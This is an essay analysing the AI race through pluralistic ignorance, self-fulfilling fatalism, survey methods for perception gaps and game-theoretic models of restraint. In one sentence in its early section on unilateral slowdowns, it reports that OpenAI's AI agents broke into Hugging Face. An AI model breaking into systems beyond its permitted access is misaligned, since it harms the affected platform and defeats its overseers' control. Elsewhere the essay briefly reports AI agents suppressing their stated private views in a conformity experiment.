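# Pluralistic ignorance and self-fulfilling fatalism in the AI race

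## The claim that people in the AI race misjudge one another

The AI race is the competition among a handful of companies, and between the United States and China, to build the most capable artificial intelligence. Many participants say that a slower pace would be better, but they keep building. One explanation is that they do not know how many of their colleagues and competitors agree with them. Social psychologists use the term pluralistic ignorance for cases where most members of a group hold a view but wrongly believe that most others do not. A related idea is self-fulfilling fatalism, in which people believe that nothing can stop the race and keep it going by acting on that belief. A simpler possibility is that the participants understand one another perfectly well and race because whoever stops will lose.

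Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." The same month, Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, wrote that no company had solved alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what people intend) or monitoring well enough to continue responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Three days earlier, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, which made major gains in science, coding and cybersecurity, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, left the company rather than contribute to the race. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone, and added that he believed Anthropic was trying its best. By November, 1,171 employees of AI companies had signed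 *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a request for tools to slow the whole field. Drawing on more than two dozen sources, Madison Mills reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026) that the debate had by then moved on to whether to train new models at all.

In a 2026 commentary on the business site Huxiu, a Chinese critic accused Pachocki of holding both that his own side must be fastest and that everyone should slow down. The critic concluded that only the first half of such an argument can ever take effect (虎嗅网, *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住*, roughly "We must not let Silicon Valley's talk of AI brakes scare us").

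### The race, and two ways of slowing it

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. A model is the program behind a product like ChatGPT, and training is the long and costly computation that gives it its abilities. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) described these companies as engaged in "an outright race to win market share and attract investor cash". Amodei, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), said American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. With gaps this small, a company that stopped making progress for half a year could lose its place.

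Between the United States and China, the stake is power more than revenue. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026. Despite its warnings, Anthropic has argued that democracies must lead in AI because the leaders can shape the rules and norms that govern it. The same reasoning gives China grounds not to slow down. According to the 虎嗅网 commentary, a country that is behind will never catch up if it slows down, and international audits and mandatory standards would write the present ranking of industries into law.

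In a unilateral slowdown, one company or country slows its AI development while its rivals do not. Anthropic did this in November 2026, when it delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. OpenAI had also paused parts of its model development that summer, after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. In a coordinated slowdown, the main developers slow down together under an agreement or a common rule. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" in place of ad hoc decisions (Fortune, 2026).

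Anthropic wrote in a June 2026 essay, quoted in Nicholas Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. A pause by one lab alone, the company wrote, "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation that is missing. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai explained the commercial side of this reasoning, arguing that a lab that halts falls behind without gaining the safety it halted for.

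A slowdown can be both coordinated and unilateral. If every American lab slowed under an American law while Chinese labs carried on, the slowdown would be coordinated among the companies but unilateral for the country. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AI above a specified level of capability appears within a jurisdiction, which may be the United States or a group of countries. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, doubted that a slowdown in the United States alone would be enough. He argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. If he is right, what Americans and Chinese believe about each other matters more than what the staff of two San Francisco companies believe about each other.

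### What people think, and what they think others think

A first-order belief is what a person thinks about a matter, here the risk or pace of AI. A second-order belief is what a person thinks other people think about it. A person's own view can differ from the view they attribute to others. A former trainee teacher, writing for Big Think, recalled being advised early on not to ask "Does everyone understand?", because everyone will nod. A pupil who is lost has the first-order belief that the lesson makes no sense to her. When she sees the others nodding, she forms the second-order belief that they have followed it. So she nods too, and other pupils take her nod as a sign that she understands. The lesson can therefore continue even when the whole class is lost.

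The pupils are mistaken about one another, and thinking more about the lesson would not correct this. Each infers what the others believe from their behaviour, which is a poor guide when speaking up is embarrassing. An engineer at a frontier lab who watches colleagues finish one model and start the next has much the same kind of evidence about what those colleagues believe.

People who worry about AI have discussed this idea for some years. Katja Grace (2021) examined a claim by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, that there is "no fire alarm" for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. On her reading of him, a fire alarm helps more by making it socially acceptable to act as if there might be a fire than by informing people of one. Yudkowsky expected no event in AI to make acting on the risk socially acceptable in this way.

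### The argument in four premises

Applied to the race, the thought becomes an argument with four premises:

1. Many staff of frontier labs, and many policymakers, are privately worried about racing.
2. They underestimate how many others are.
3. That error, and not competition alone, keeps them from acting.
4. Revealing the agreement would make coordination possible.

"Acting" means different things for different people. A researcher can speak up, sign a letter or resign; an executive can delay a training run or propose terms to a rival; a legislator can draft a rule. The conclusion follows only if all four premises hold. Even nearly universal worry wouldn't show that people misjudge one another, since they could all be open about it. People could also be wrong about how worried others are without it affecting what anyone does. And if they learned the truth and acted on it, the race still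 might not slow down.

Much of the argument's appeal is that the remedy would be simple. If ignorance of one another's views is what holds people back, a good survey or a well-timed public statement could achieve what would otherwise require treaties and inspectors.

### The rival explanation

Suppose that every researcher, executive and official in the race could read the minds of all the others, and found the same worry in each. On the rival explanation nothing would change. A lab that slowed would still lose customers, investors and staff to the labs that did not, and the dangerous system would arrive anyway, with somebody else's name on it. Everyone knows the others are worried, and each still gains by racing. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* takes this view in its title, which borrows the game theorists' name for a situation where each side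 does better by racing whatever the other does, though both prefer joint restraint. (Whether the payoffs really have that form is open to dispute, and Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, argued that they may not.)

This account can explain the public statements that make the labs' behaviour look odd. A person can sincerely want a rule that binds everyone and still decline to follow it alone. Anthropic's offer to pause if others verifiably pause is what one would expect from a company that understands its rivals and does not trust them to go first. Better knowledge of the others' feelings might even make matters worse, since news that a competitor is about to slow down out of conscience raises the reward for pressing on. Felstead adds that each lab might believe it is more careful than its competitors and conclude that it is the one that ought to keep going. Such a lab can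 accept that its rivals are anxious and still doubt their competence.

The two explanations differ over what people know, and it is important to distinguish knowing what others *think* about the race from knowing what they will *do*. A worried executive who expects a worried rival to race may be right about both the worry and the racing. The four-premise argument succeeds only if people's pessimism about what others will do rests at least partly on a mistake about what others think.

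### What would count for and against each premise

Testing premise 1, that many insiders are privately worried, would require confidential answers from people who work in frontier labs and in government. The premise would gain support if most of them preferred to slow down provided that others did too. Widespread indifference, or signs that the public worry is for show, would count against it. Some critics suspect that the worry is for show. "I don't think it's a genuine call to slow down," Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, said of Anthropic's June proposal in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. Alex Bores, a New York legislator quoted by Axios, pointed to technology companies' long habit of announcing one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. The argument requires insiders to be more worried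 than their colleagues can see, so it would be weakened if these critics are right that insiders exaggerate their concern.

The wording of the question matters here too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei wrote that the industry needs to slow down, but also that "stopping or pausing AI development is both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, followed by hard bargaining with China. A survey that asked only whether people were worried would count the two as agreeing, but a coordinated slowdown needs them to agree on more than being worried.

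Testing premise 2, that people underestimate how many others are worried, requires two figures from the same group at about the same time: the share who are worried, and the share that members guess are worried. Guesses well below the true share would support the premise. Accurate guesses, which the rival explanation predicts, would refute it, however worried people were. It also matters whose opinion people are guessing. An AI researcher may judge close colleagues correctly but misjudge executives, people at another company, or officials in Beijing. Employees at several frontier companies told Mills that their executives had lost touch with how severe the risks are. The employees may be right, or they may be misjudging their executives; only the executives' own confidential answers could settle it. The survey's date matters too, because a letter with a thousand signatures can change people's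 guesses.

The third premise is the hardest to establish because it is a claim about causes. An experiment could test it by telling some worried people, chosen at random, how many of their peers agree with them, and then comparing what they do with what the other worried people do. It would favour the premise if the informed group spoke, signed or refused more often, and count against it if only their guesses about their peers changed. A correlation between thinking oneself alone and keeping quiet would not be enough, because quiet people may have fewer conversations from which to learn what others think.

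Such a null result would not by itself show that competition is the explanation, however. Grace observed that people often accept intellectually that the danger is real without acting on that belief, and she listed motives that have little to do with rivals: fascination with the research, the hope of living to enjoy what AI might bring, and discomfort at obstructing someone else's project. Direct support for the competition explanation would come from people who know that their peers are worried, don't change course, and would do so if they were assured that their competitors were bound.

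Premise 4, that revealing the agreement would make coordination possible, can be read in two ways. The modest reading is that people who learn they agree can begin negotiations they would not otherwise have tried. Negotiations that opened because hidden agreement was revealed would support this reading. The ambitious reading is that the knowledge is enough to bring about a slowdown, which only a lasting slowdown would support. If everyone in the field knew of the agreement and the labs still neither negotiated nor slowed down, that would be evidence against both readings.

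Some obstacles to a pause would remain even if everyone's private views were known. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, described Anthropic's proposal as an extremely complex process of arms control, since labs in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions and each would want proof that the others had. American antitrust law is another obstacle, because a pause agreed among competitors is formally a joint restriction of output. Felstead warned that a court could condemn such a pause without examining the safety reasons for it. If frontier labs discovered that they agreed but their lawyers forbade them to act together, premise 4 would fail on its ambitious reading, while premises 2 and 3 might still be true.

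## What pluralistic ignorance is and how it is measured

Premise 2, that worried people underestimate how many others are worried, is a claim of pluralistic ignorance. In the strict sense, the term means that most members of a group hold a view that most members believe is a minority view. It doesn't apply if only a third of a lab's staff are worried, because they are right to think they are a minority. It also doesn't apply if nearly everyone is worried and nearly everyone guesses that 60% are, because they still know they are in the majority even though their guesses are too low.

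Miller (2023), in *A century of pluralistic ignorance*, adds that only a group can be pluralistically ignorant. One engineer misreading her colleagues is not enough; enough engineers must make the same mistake in the same direction. Members of such a group are confident in their wrong answer, whereas people who had no idea what their colleagues thought might ask. Many researchers, including Miller, use the term more loosely for any systematic error that a group makes about its own members' attitudes, so it helps to check which sense a study uses.

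### From fraternity votes to campus drinking

The American social psychologist Floyd Allport wrote of an "illusion of universality of opinions" in 1924. He and his student Daniel Katz introduced the term "pluralistic ignorance" in a 1931 book, after surveying students at Syracuse University. Most white fraternity members said privately that they had no objection to admitting racial minorities, but most also voted consistently to exclude them. Fear of disapproval could explain this if the tolerant members had been a minority. They were the majority, but their answers to other questions showed that they thought they were a minority.

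Richard Schanck, another of Allport's students, found something similar in a small community he called Elm Hollow. *The Effects of the Outdoor Action Frosh Trip on Freshmen's Adaptation* (Wardwell, 1999) retells the case. A Baptist church leader, "Mrs. Salt", spoke out for strict views, and hardly anyone contradicted her in public. When Schanck interviewed church members, they thought the other members' private views were much closer to Mrs. Salt's than to their own.

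Psychologists then largely neglected the subject for fifty years. In 1993 Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller, who also wrote the review above, published four studies of drinking at Princeton University. Social life there centred on eating clubs that served free alcohol from Thursday to Saturday night. Prentice and Miller suspected that many students disliked the amount of drinking but pretended to be comfortable with it because everyone else seemed comfortable. They first asked students how comfortable they were with drinking at Princeton, and how comfortable the average undergraduate was. Students rated themselves as much less comfortable than the average student. Students in general cannot be less comfortable than the average student, because in a fair sample the average of everyone's own ratings is the average student's comfort. The students also overestimated how similar their peers' attitudes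 were to one another.

This design left some room for doubt because the question about oneself always came first and "the average student" is vague. In the second study, therefore, half the students answered about other people first, and all of them rated their friends instead of an average student. They still rated themselves as less comfortable than their friends.

In their third study, Prentice and Miller questioned second-year students in September and again about eight weeks later. The men's attitudes moved towards what they had wrongly believed to be the norm, while the women's did not. Such conformity can remove the evidence of pluralistic ignorance, because if enough people adopt the attitude they wrongly attributed to others, the attribution becomes correct. If a survey of a frontier lab found that staff were calm and believed their colleagues were too, the same people might still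 have been worried, and have misjudged one another, a few years earlier.

The fourth study was about a new ban on beer kegs. Students thought the average student disliked the ban more than they did. Those who felt their own view differed from the average in this way offered to collect fewer signatures against the ban and to spend fewer hours on a protest. They also expected to attend fewer reunions and donate less to the university. Of the four studies, this one comes closest to premise 3, that misjudging others keeps people from acting, but the finding is a correlation. Students with weak ties to the campus may both misjudge their peers and avoid petitions.

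An earlier survey by Perkins and Berkowitz measured what share of students held each view, which comfort ratings do not show. *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students* (Schroeder and Prentice, 1998) reports the results. Students chose which of five statements was closest to their own feelings about drinking and which was closest to "the general campus attitude". Almost two thirds chose for themselves the moderate statement that getting drunk now and then was fine if it did not interfere with grades or responsibilities. Fewer than 20% chose either of two more permissive statements for themselves, but over 60% chose one of those two as the campus attitude.

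Schroeder and Prentice also separate what people approve of from what they do. They describe the Princeton students' error as misjudging what their peers approved of. An engineer can likewise see quite accurately how hard her colleagues are working on the next model and be wrong about how they feel about it.

### How a front passes for agreement

Oddly, people who make this mistake have good evidence against it from their own experience. The confused pupil who nods along knows that she is hiding her confusion, and could suppose that everyone else who nods is doing the same.

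Wardwell describes experiments that Miller and McFarland ran to find out why pluralistic ignorance occurs. In the first, participants sat alone with an almost incomprehensible paper and could go to the experimenter if they had serious trouble understanding it. On average they guessed that 37% of participants would ask for help, but none did. In the second, people read the paper in groups of three to eight. The experimenter told some groups that they could ask for help and did not mention it to the others. Again nobody asked, but people in the groups that could ask rated their own understanding, relative to the rest of their group, significantly lower than people in the other groups did. Those who could ask seem to have taken the others' silence as a sign of understanding and put their own down to embarrassment. In the groups that could not ask, silence was no sign of whether someone understood.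 In a third study, students rated themselves higher than the average student on traits associated with social inhibition. They apparently thought that the fear of looking foolish affected them more than it affected other people.

Miller describes another cause, the illusion of transparency, which is people's tendency to overestimate how much their feelings show. An engineer who half-jokingly mentions a danger may believe she has made her alarm plain, while her colleagues hear a joke. When nobody takes up her concern, she concludes that they disagree with her.

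These errors arise among people who can observe one another. In a larger group, people may go wrong because the members they see are unrepresentative. Studies of prisons found that guards and inmates each thought their own side was more hostile to the other than it was. Researchers traced this to hardliners, who tended to make themselves spokesmen for their side. People in visible positions also tend to express more commitment to their institution's values than they feel. A researcher who judges a rival lab by its chief executive's interviews, or Chinese developers by official statements, can be misled in this way. Meeting more people would correct an unrepresentative sample, but it would help much less if everyone were keeping up the same public front, because the new acquaintances would keep it up too.

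### Neighbouring ideas

Preference falsification is the economist Timur Kuran's term for publicly stating a preference one does not hold because honesty could hurt one socially or professionally. In Kuran's account, people weigh the satisfaction of speaking their minds against the damage to their reputation. Individuals can falsify their preferences without producing pluralistic ignorance, which is a group's shared mistake about what its members think. For example, people may all applaud a speech and all know that the applause is insincere. In practice, the two reinforce each other, because people take what others say in public as evidence of what they believe.

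Researchers sometimes treat any mismatch between private and public opinion as pluralistic ignorance. Lütz and Wardil (2024), in *The Evolution of Pluralistic Ignorance*, object to mathematical models that do this, because pluralistic ignorance must also involve a misread group norm. The objection also applies to *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026), which reports pluralistic ignorance in groups of AI agents. Each group had 20 agents, 16 of them instructed to oppose a policy privately. A group counted as a case if more than half of the 16 voiced no opposition in the discussion. Across eight language models, between 64% and 94% of these dissenters conformed. But in the main experiment the prompts supplied the belief that others approved, and nobody asked the agents how many others they thought were opposed, so the figures measure conformity rather than misread norms.

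The false consensus effect is people's tendency to overestimate how much others are like them. It can occur together with pluralistic ignorance, though the two sound like opposites, because false consensus is a correlation between people's own views and their guesses about others' views, while pluralistic ignorance concerns how far those guesses as a whole are from what others actually think. A different bias, false uniqueness, leads people to think they are better than average. It fits Felstead's example of labs that each believe they are the most careful.

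A group can arrive at pluralistic ignorance through the spiral of silence, a process described by the German researcher Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann. A vocal minority comes to look like the majority, and members of the real majority fall silent, which strengthens that impression. People who correctly think they are in the minority may fall silent too, though, so the process doesn't always involve pluralistic ignorance.

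The bystander effect is people's tendency to be less likely to help in an emergency when others are present. Bibb Latané and John Darley let what looked like smoke into a room where people were filling in questionnaires. According to Simply Psychology's *Pluralistic Ignorance*, 75% of those who sat alone reported it, compared with 38% in groups of three. Pluralistic ignorance partly explains the effect, since each person took the others' calm as a sign that nothing was wrong. Diffusion of responsibility, in which everyone recognises the emergency but expects somebody else to deal with it, also contributes.

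That second mechanism does not require anyone to be mistaken about what others think. Neither does a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain from a joint effort but each does better by leaving it to the others. The rival explanation of the AI race is that it is a collective action problem.

### Four silent employees

Four hypothetical employees of frontier labs are worried about the pace of development and stay silent in meetings. Ana thinks her colleagues are calm, but most are as worried as she is. Ben knows most of his colleagues are worried. He keeps quiet because he expects his manager to hold his concerns against him, and if he also praises the schedule, he is falsifying his preference. Carla also knows her colleagues are worried and isn't afraid to speak up, but she sees no use in it while rival labs carry on. Dev, who works at a different lab, thinks his colleagues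 are calm, and he is right.

Only Ana makes the error, and her lab is in a state of pluralistic ignorance only if most of her colleagues make it too. An observer in the meeting room could not tell her apart from the other three. If all four read an accurate survey of their own labs, only Ana would learn something about her colleagues. Ben would instead need protection from his manager, Carla would need some assurance about the rivals, and Dev would have to change his colleagues' minds.

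Ben may also be part of the reason Ana is wrong, if they share an office. A few people who have accurate beliefs but good reasons to stay silent can mislead many others.

### Computing a perception gap

The perception gap is the actual share of a group that holds a view minus the average of its members' estimates of that share. Suppose 400 of a lab's 1,000 employees answer a confidential survey, and 280 of the 400 (70%) say they are worried about the pace. On average, the respondents estimate that 45% of their colleagues are worried. The gap is 70 − 45 = 25 percentage points.

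An average estimate of 45% can come from very different sets of guesses. If half the staff guess 80% and half guess 10%, the mean is 45%, but half the staff correctly believe that most staff are worried. A report should therefore also give the proportion of respondents whose estimate is below 50%. If that proportion is more than half, the lab meets the strict definition.

Splitting the estimates by respondents' own views shows how false consensus can coexist with pluralistic ignorance. If the worried employees guess 48% on average and the others guess 38%, the overall mean is 0.7 × 48 + 0.3 × 38 = 45%. The worried employees guess higher, which is the pattern of false consensus, but both groups' guesses are far below the actual 70%.

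Many studies instead score each person by subtracting their own attitude from the attitude they attribute to others. *I Want to but I Won't*, a 2017 study of paternity leave in Japan by Miyajima and Yamaguchi, points out that the same score can reflect different beliefs. A man who rates his own attitude 6 ("strongly positive") and other men's 4 ("slightly positive") thinks they agree with him, but less strongly. A man who answers 4 for himself and 2 for others gets the same score, but thinks they are against paternity leave.

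The two figures must also describe the same group. *The Illusion of Disapproval*, a study of attitudes to tattooed teachers, reports a gap of about 70 points between the share of secondary school pupils who accepted such teachers and the share who thought teachers accepted them. Among practising teachers, the gap was 12 points. Only the teachers' gap meets the requirement, because the pupils' gap compares their own attitudes with their beliefs about a different group.

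### What can fake a gap

People tend to overestimate small shares and underestimate large ones, so their guesses on any subject tend to be too close to 50%. If respondents report a figure halfway between what they believe and 50%, staff who know that 70% are worried will say 60%, and the survey will show a 10-point gap even though there is no misperception. This bias cannot explain an average guess below 50% when the true share is above 50%, because respondents who said 45% under this rule would believe the share was 40%.

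Geiger, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change*, found that people in all 11 countries they studied underestimated how many of their compatriots accept that humans contribute to climate change. The gap was smallest in Indonesia, at 7.5 percentage points, and largest in Brazil, at 20.8. These countries also had the smallest and largest actual majorities, at 71% and 88%, so guesses that leaned towards the middle of the scale would be enough to produce this order. Subtracting the gaps gives average guesses of roughly 64% in Indonesia and 67% in Brazil, so people there seem to have known that most of their compatriots held this view. These perception gaps don't meet the strict definition of pluralistic ignorance.

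The number of answer options also affects the estimates. Someone with no idea who divides 100% evenly among five options gives each 20%, so ignorance alone can push the estimate for a majority view well below half.

A gap can also arise because the people who answer a survey differ from those who don't. In the example above, 600 of the 1,000 employees did not reply. Suppose that only 450 of the 1,000 are worried, and that 280 of those 450 answer (62%), while only 120 of the 550 who are not worried answer (22%). The survey will show 70% worried, even though the average estimate of 45% is correct. The whole 25-point gap comes from worried people being nearly three times as likely to respond, and a questionnaire about the dangers of AI could easily produce a difference that large.

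Vague wording can also produce a gap between people's own attitudes and those they attribute to others, even when nobody is mistaken. Perkins and Berkowitz asked about the "general campus attitude", which might mean what most students privately feel or the attitude they display at parties. A student who interpreted it the second way could call the campus permissive without misjudging anyone's private views. The question "Are your colleagues concerned about AI?" has the same problem. An employee may think of extinction when she answers for herself, but of lunch conversations when she answers for her colleagues.

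Lastly, people may not answer truthfully about themselves. Wade (2010), a sociologist, discussed figures in which students perceived more drug and alcohol use around them than they reported for themselves. She wrote that the students may have misjudged their peers, or they may have under-reported their own use, in which case their perceptions were nearer the truth. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* raises a related objection to polling people about the social rules a robot should follow, since people who think nobody shares their view may hide it from the pollster too. In a frontier lab, the distortion could go either way. Employees who fear their employer will understate their worry, and the measured gap will be smaller than the real one. Where worry is the respectable attitude, staff may overstate it, which will create a gap that does not come from misjudging colleagues.

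### A survey that could separate these

An outside body would draw names at random from the staff lists of several labs and invite those people to a survey on working life, with no mention of AI risk in the title. It would then contact a random sample of non-respondents personally and offer them payment to take part. If these late respondents were much less worried than the early ones, the unadjusted share of worried staff would be too high.

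The question about oneself should describe a specific choice, such as "Would you want your company to slow down if the other main developers had to do the same?" The question about others should refer to that one: "Of 100 colleagues at your company, how many would answer yes if nobody could trace the answer?" Half the respondents would get the questions in reverse order, as in Prentice and Miller's second study.

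To measure the lean towards the middle, the survey would also ask staff to estimate how many of them share a harmless trait that about 70% have, such as having joined within the past three years. If they estimate 62%, the lean accounts for about 8 points, and 17 of the 25 remain. The researchers should also decide beforehand how large a remainder counts as a misperception. Geiger and colleagues set their threshold at 5 points, while earlier work had treated errors under 10 points as accurate.

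An old survey technique uses a coin to help people answer honestly about themselves. Each respondent tosses a coin in private, says yes if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. A yes doesn't reveal any one person's true answer, but researchers can still estimate the share of people for whom the true answer is yes. If that share is 70%, then 50% + 0.5 × 70% = 85% will say yes, and doubling 85 and subtracting 100 gives 70. Half the sample would use the coin and half would answer the question directly. A higher estimated share in the coin group would mean that fear had kept some people from saying yes when asked directly. If the embarrassing answer is "no", respondents can say no on heads instead. The technique reduces precision because the calculation doubles any sampling error in the yes count.

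*Misperceptions of Support for Climate Policy Represent Multiple Phenomena* (Lees, Colaizzi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes misjudging how others feel about a single policy from misjudging how they rank several. Staff might know that their colleagues would like a slower pace but wrongly think those colleagues care more about beating a rival to the next release. The survey should therefore ask people to rank a few aims by their own priorities, and then as they think their colleagues would.

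Two further questions would tell Ana, Ben and Carla apart. The first is how many of the same 100 colleagues would say yes in front of their managers. Ana might guess 30 for the untraceable answer and 25 for the public one. Ben and Carla, who know that their colleagues' public views differ from their private ones, might guess 70 and 10. The second is what respondents expect would happen to their own careers and to the pace of the rival labs if they spoke up. Ben would write about his career, and Carla about the rivals.

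## When believing in the race keeps it going

Carla, the hypothetical employee who stays silent because she expects rival labs to carry on regardless, may be right about those labs. Their worried staff may be keeping quiet for the same reason, and their executives may be pressing ahead because hers are. If so, everyone is right that the race will continue, but it continues partly because they act on that belief.

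The American sociologist Robert Merton described this pattern in a 1948 essay, "The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy". His best-known example is a run on a solvent bank. A rumour spreads that the bank is insolvent, depositors hurry to withdraw their money, and the withdrawals make it insolvent. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief that becomes true because of how people respond to it. He added that the outcome then looks like proof that whoever made the prediction was right from the start.

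Self-fulfilling fatalism about the AI race combines the belief that the others will race with the belief that they would race whatever anybody else expected or did. The first belief is true while a race is on. If the fatalist is mistaken, the mistake is in thinking that what anybody else expects or does makes no difference to whether the others race.

The AI race might continue even if developers stopped believing it was inevitable, just as Merton's bank would have failed without a run if it had really lost its depositors' money. Fatalism about AI is self-fulfilling only if developers would hold back once they expected one another to do so.

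### "If we do not build it, someone else will"

"We cannot get out of this arms race even if we wanted to," Hunter Ash wrote in 2026, in a passage quoted in *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026). The usual argument for that conclusion has six premises:

1. Someone can build a very powerful AI system soon.
2. Whoever controls it first will gain a decisive advantage over everyone else.
3. Our safety and prosperity depend on who that is.
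4. Our rivals are racing to build it, or will.
5. They would do so even if we held back.
6. Our joining in adds little to the danger.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) give the first four as the assumptions behind the view that a country should race. They discuss the other two as an objection to their own case against racing.

Premise 1 is about engineering and money, premise 2 is about technology and military power, and premise 3 is mostly about what we value. Fewer actors could be the "someone" in premise 1 than it seems. *On Inevitability* (2026) points out that only a few companies in the world's two largest economies can advance the frontier, and that each small advance costs them hundreds of billions of dollars. The essay also objects to moving from "someone will build it eventually" to "we may as well build it now".

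Premises 4 and 5 depend on what other people believe, because rivals choose their own pace partly by guessing ours. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent assumed both premises when he said that America can't pause because the Chinese won't. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject premise 5. They argue that a country that races may lead its opponent to conclude that racing is necessary or, falsely, that joint restraint is not feasible. They take no position on what a country should do if it were certain that its opponent would race regardless, because they think no country is ever that certain.

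Premise 6 often rests on a person's belief that they would be more careful than their rivals. In a 2023 essay for Time, Katja Grace imagined a crowd on thin ice who could all reach riches on the far shore by stepping carefully. But one person reasons that Bob might sprint and that he could sprint more carefully than Bob, and Bob may be reasoning the same way about him.

### A threshold for restraint

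A small game shows when expectations matter. Two labs each choose to restrain themselves or to race. The table gives one lab's payoffs, and the other lab's payoffs mirror them.

| | The rival restrains | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **The lab restrains** | a | d |
| **The lab races** | b | c |

Let p be the probability, in the lab's own estimate, that its rival will restrain. The lab can expect pa + (1 − p)d from restraint and pb + (1 − p)c from racing. Restraint is at least as good when

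pa + (1 − p)d ≥ pb + (1 − p)c,

or, after collecting terms,

p(a − b) ≥ (1 − p)(c − d).

On the left is what the lab gains by restraining if its rival restrains too, weighted by how likely that is. On the right is what it loses by restraining if its rival races. When a > b and c > d, both differences are positive, and the condition becomes

p ≥ (c − d) / ((a − b) + (c − d)).

Suppose each lab gets a = 10 if both hold back, b = 7 if it races alone, c = 3 if both race and d = 0 if it holds back alone. Holding back is then the better choice only if a lab thinks the chance that its rival will hold back is above 3 / (3 + 3) = 0.5. A lab that puts this chance at 40% expects 4 from holding back and 4.6 from racing, so it races. At 60%, it expects 6 from holding back and 5.4 from racing, so it holds back. Two labs that both estimate 40% will therefore race and get 3 each, while the same labs at 60%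 would get 10 each, even though the technology, the market and the danger are the same. After a year of seeing its rival race, each lab will think its 40% estimate was too high.

This is an assurance game with two stable outcomes, joint restraint and joint racing, because in either one neither lab can do better by changing course alone. If each lab expects the other to race, both will keep racing, even though both would prefer joint restraint.

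If b rises to 12 and the other payoffs stay the same, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. If the rival is certain to restrain, racing yields 12 and restraint yields 10. If the rival is certain to race, racing yields 3 and restraint yields 0. Racing is better in both cases, and so at every probability in between. Changing what the labs expect of each other therefore doesn't change what they choose. Both would still prefer 10 each to 3 each, but a lab that learns its rival will restrain learns only that it can get 12 by racing. A fatalist is right about this game, and her fatalism isn't what keeps the race going.

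The two inequalities correspond to different motives. In both games c > d, so a lab fears being left behind. If b > a as well, the lab would race even if it were sure that nobody else was racing. Only that temptation turns the assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, so explaining the race by fear alone does not show that it is a prisoner's dilemma.

Pluralistic ignorance can cause this pessimism. Suppose that both labs have the payoffs 10, 7, 3 and 0, but each believes that the other's b is 12. Each then expects the other to race regardless, so it sets p close to zero and races too. Each sees the other race, which appears to confirm its mistaken belief. An accurate survey of the labs' preferences would correct that belief but might not stop the race, because a lab that prefers joint restraint may still race if it doubts that its rival has read the survey.

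The threshold also depends on the payoffs. If b rises from 7 to 9, a lab needs to be 75% confident that its rival will restrain before it will do the same. If restraining alone becomes disastrous, with d at −7, it needs to be 77% confident. If joint racing becomes more dangerous, so that c falls from 3 to 1, 25% confidence is enough, because a lab loses less by restraining alone. If c falls below d, the lab should restrain even when it is sure that its rival will not.

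### Which game are the developers playing?

The labs' racing does not show which game they are in, because pessimistic players of an assurance game race just as hard as players of a prisoner's dilemma. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, compares the labs to chess champions playing fiercely at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. They really are playing chess, but it is a poor way to win. She also pictures cities hurrying to haul wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do, though nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or enemy soldiers. Seeing other cities haul in horses does not give a city a reason to want the biggest one.

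People who model the race disagree largely because they differ on how bad it would be to lose control of an AI system, compared with losing to a rival. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an influential early model, *Racing to the Precipice*, in 2016. Teams with different levels of skill each choose how much safety to give up for speed, and the winner's level of safety is the probability of avoiding disaster. The danger can increase when there are more teams, when there is more enmity between them, or when they know more about one another's capabilities. Each team cuts corners as a correct response to what the others do, not because it is mistaken about them. But the model assumes that a disaster is no worse for a team than losing to its worst enemy.

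Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, remove that limit. Two states compete to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities in almost every field. Each state can pause, which is perfectly safe, or race, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if that state wins. The outcome depends on four quantities:

- the gap in capability between the states;
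- the winner's advantage, from 0 (the loser shares fully in the benefits) to 1 (winner takes all);
- uncertainty about the technology, which weakens the link between being ahead and winning;
- the cost of losing control, measured against a safe win worth 1.

With two evenly matched states, a winner-takes-all prize and the lowest uncertainty the paper charts, its formulas give a prisoner's dilemma if each state puts the harm from losing control below about 1.6. Above about 8.9, each state should pause whatever the other does. In between, each should do what it expects the other to do. If the harm is 4, for example, a state should pause if it thinks its rival is at least 31% likely to pause. If the winner's advantage falls from 1 to 0.7, this middle range runs from about 0.8 to about 5.9.

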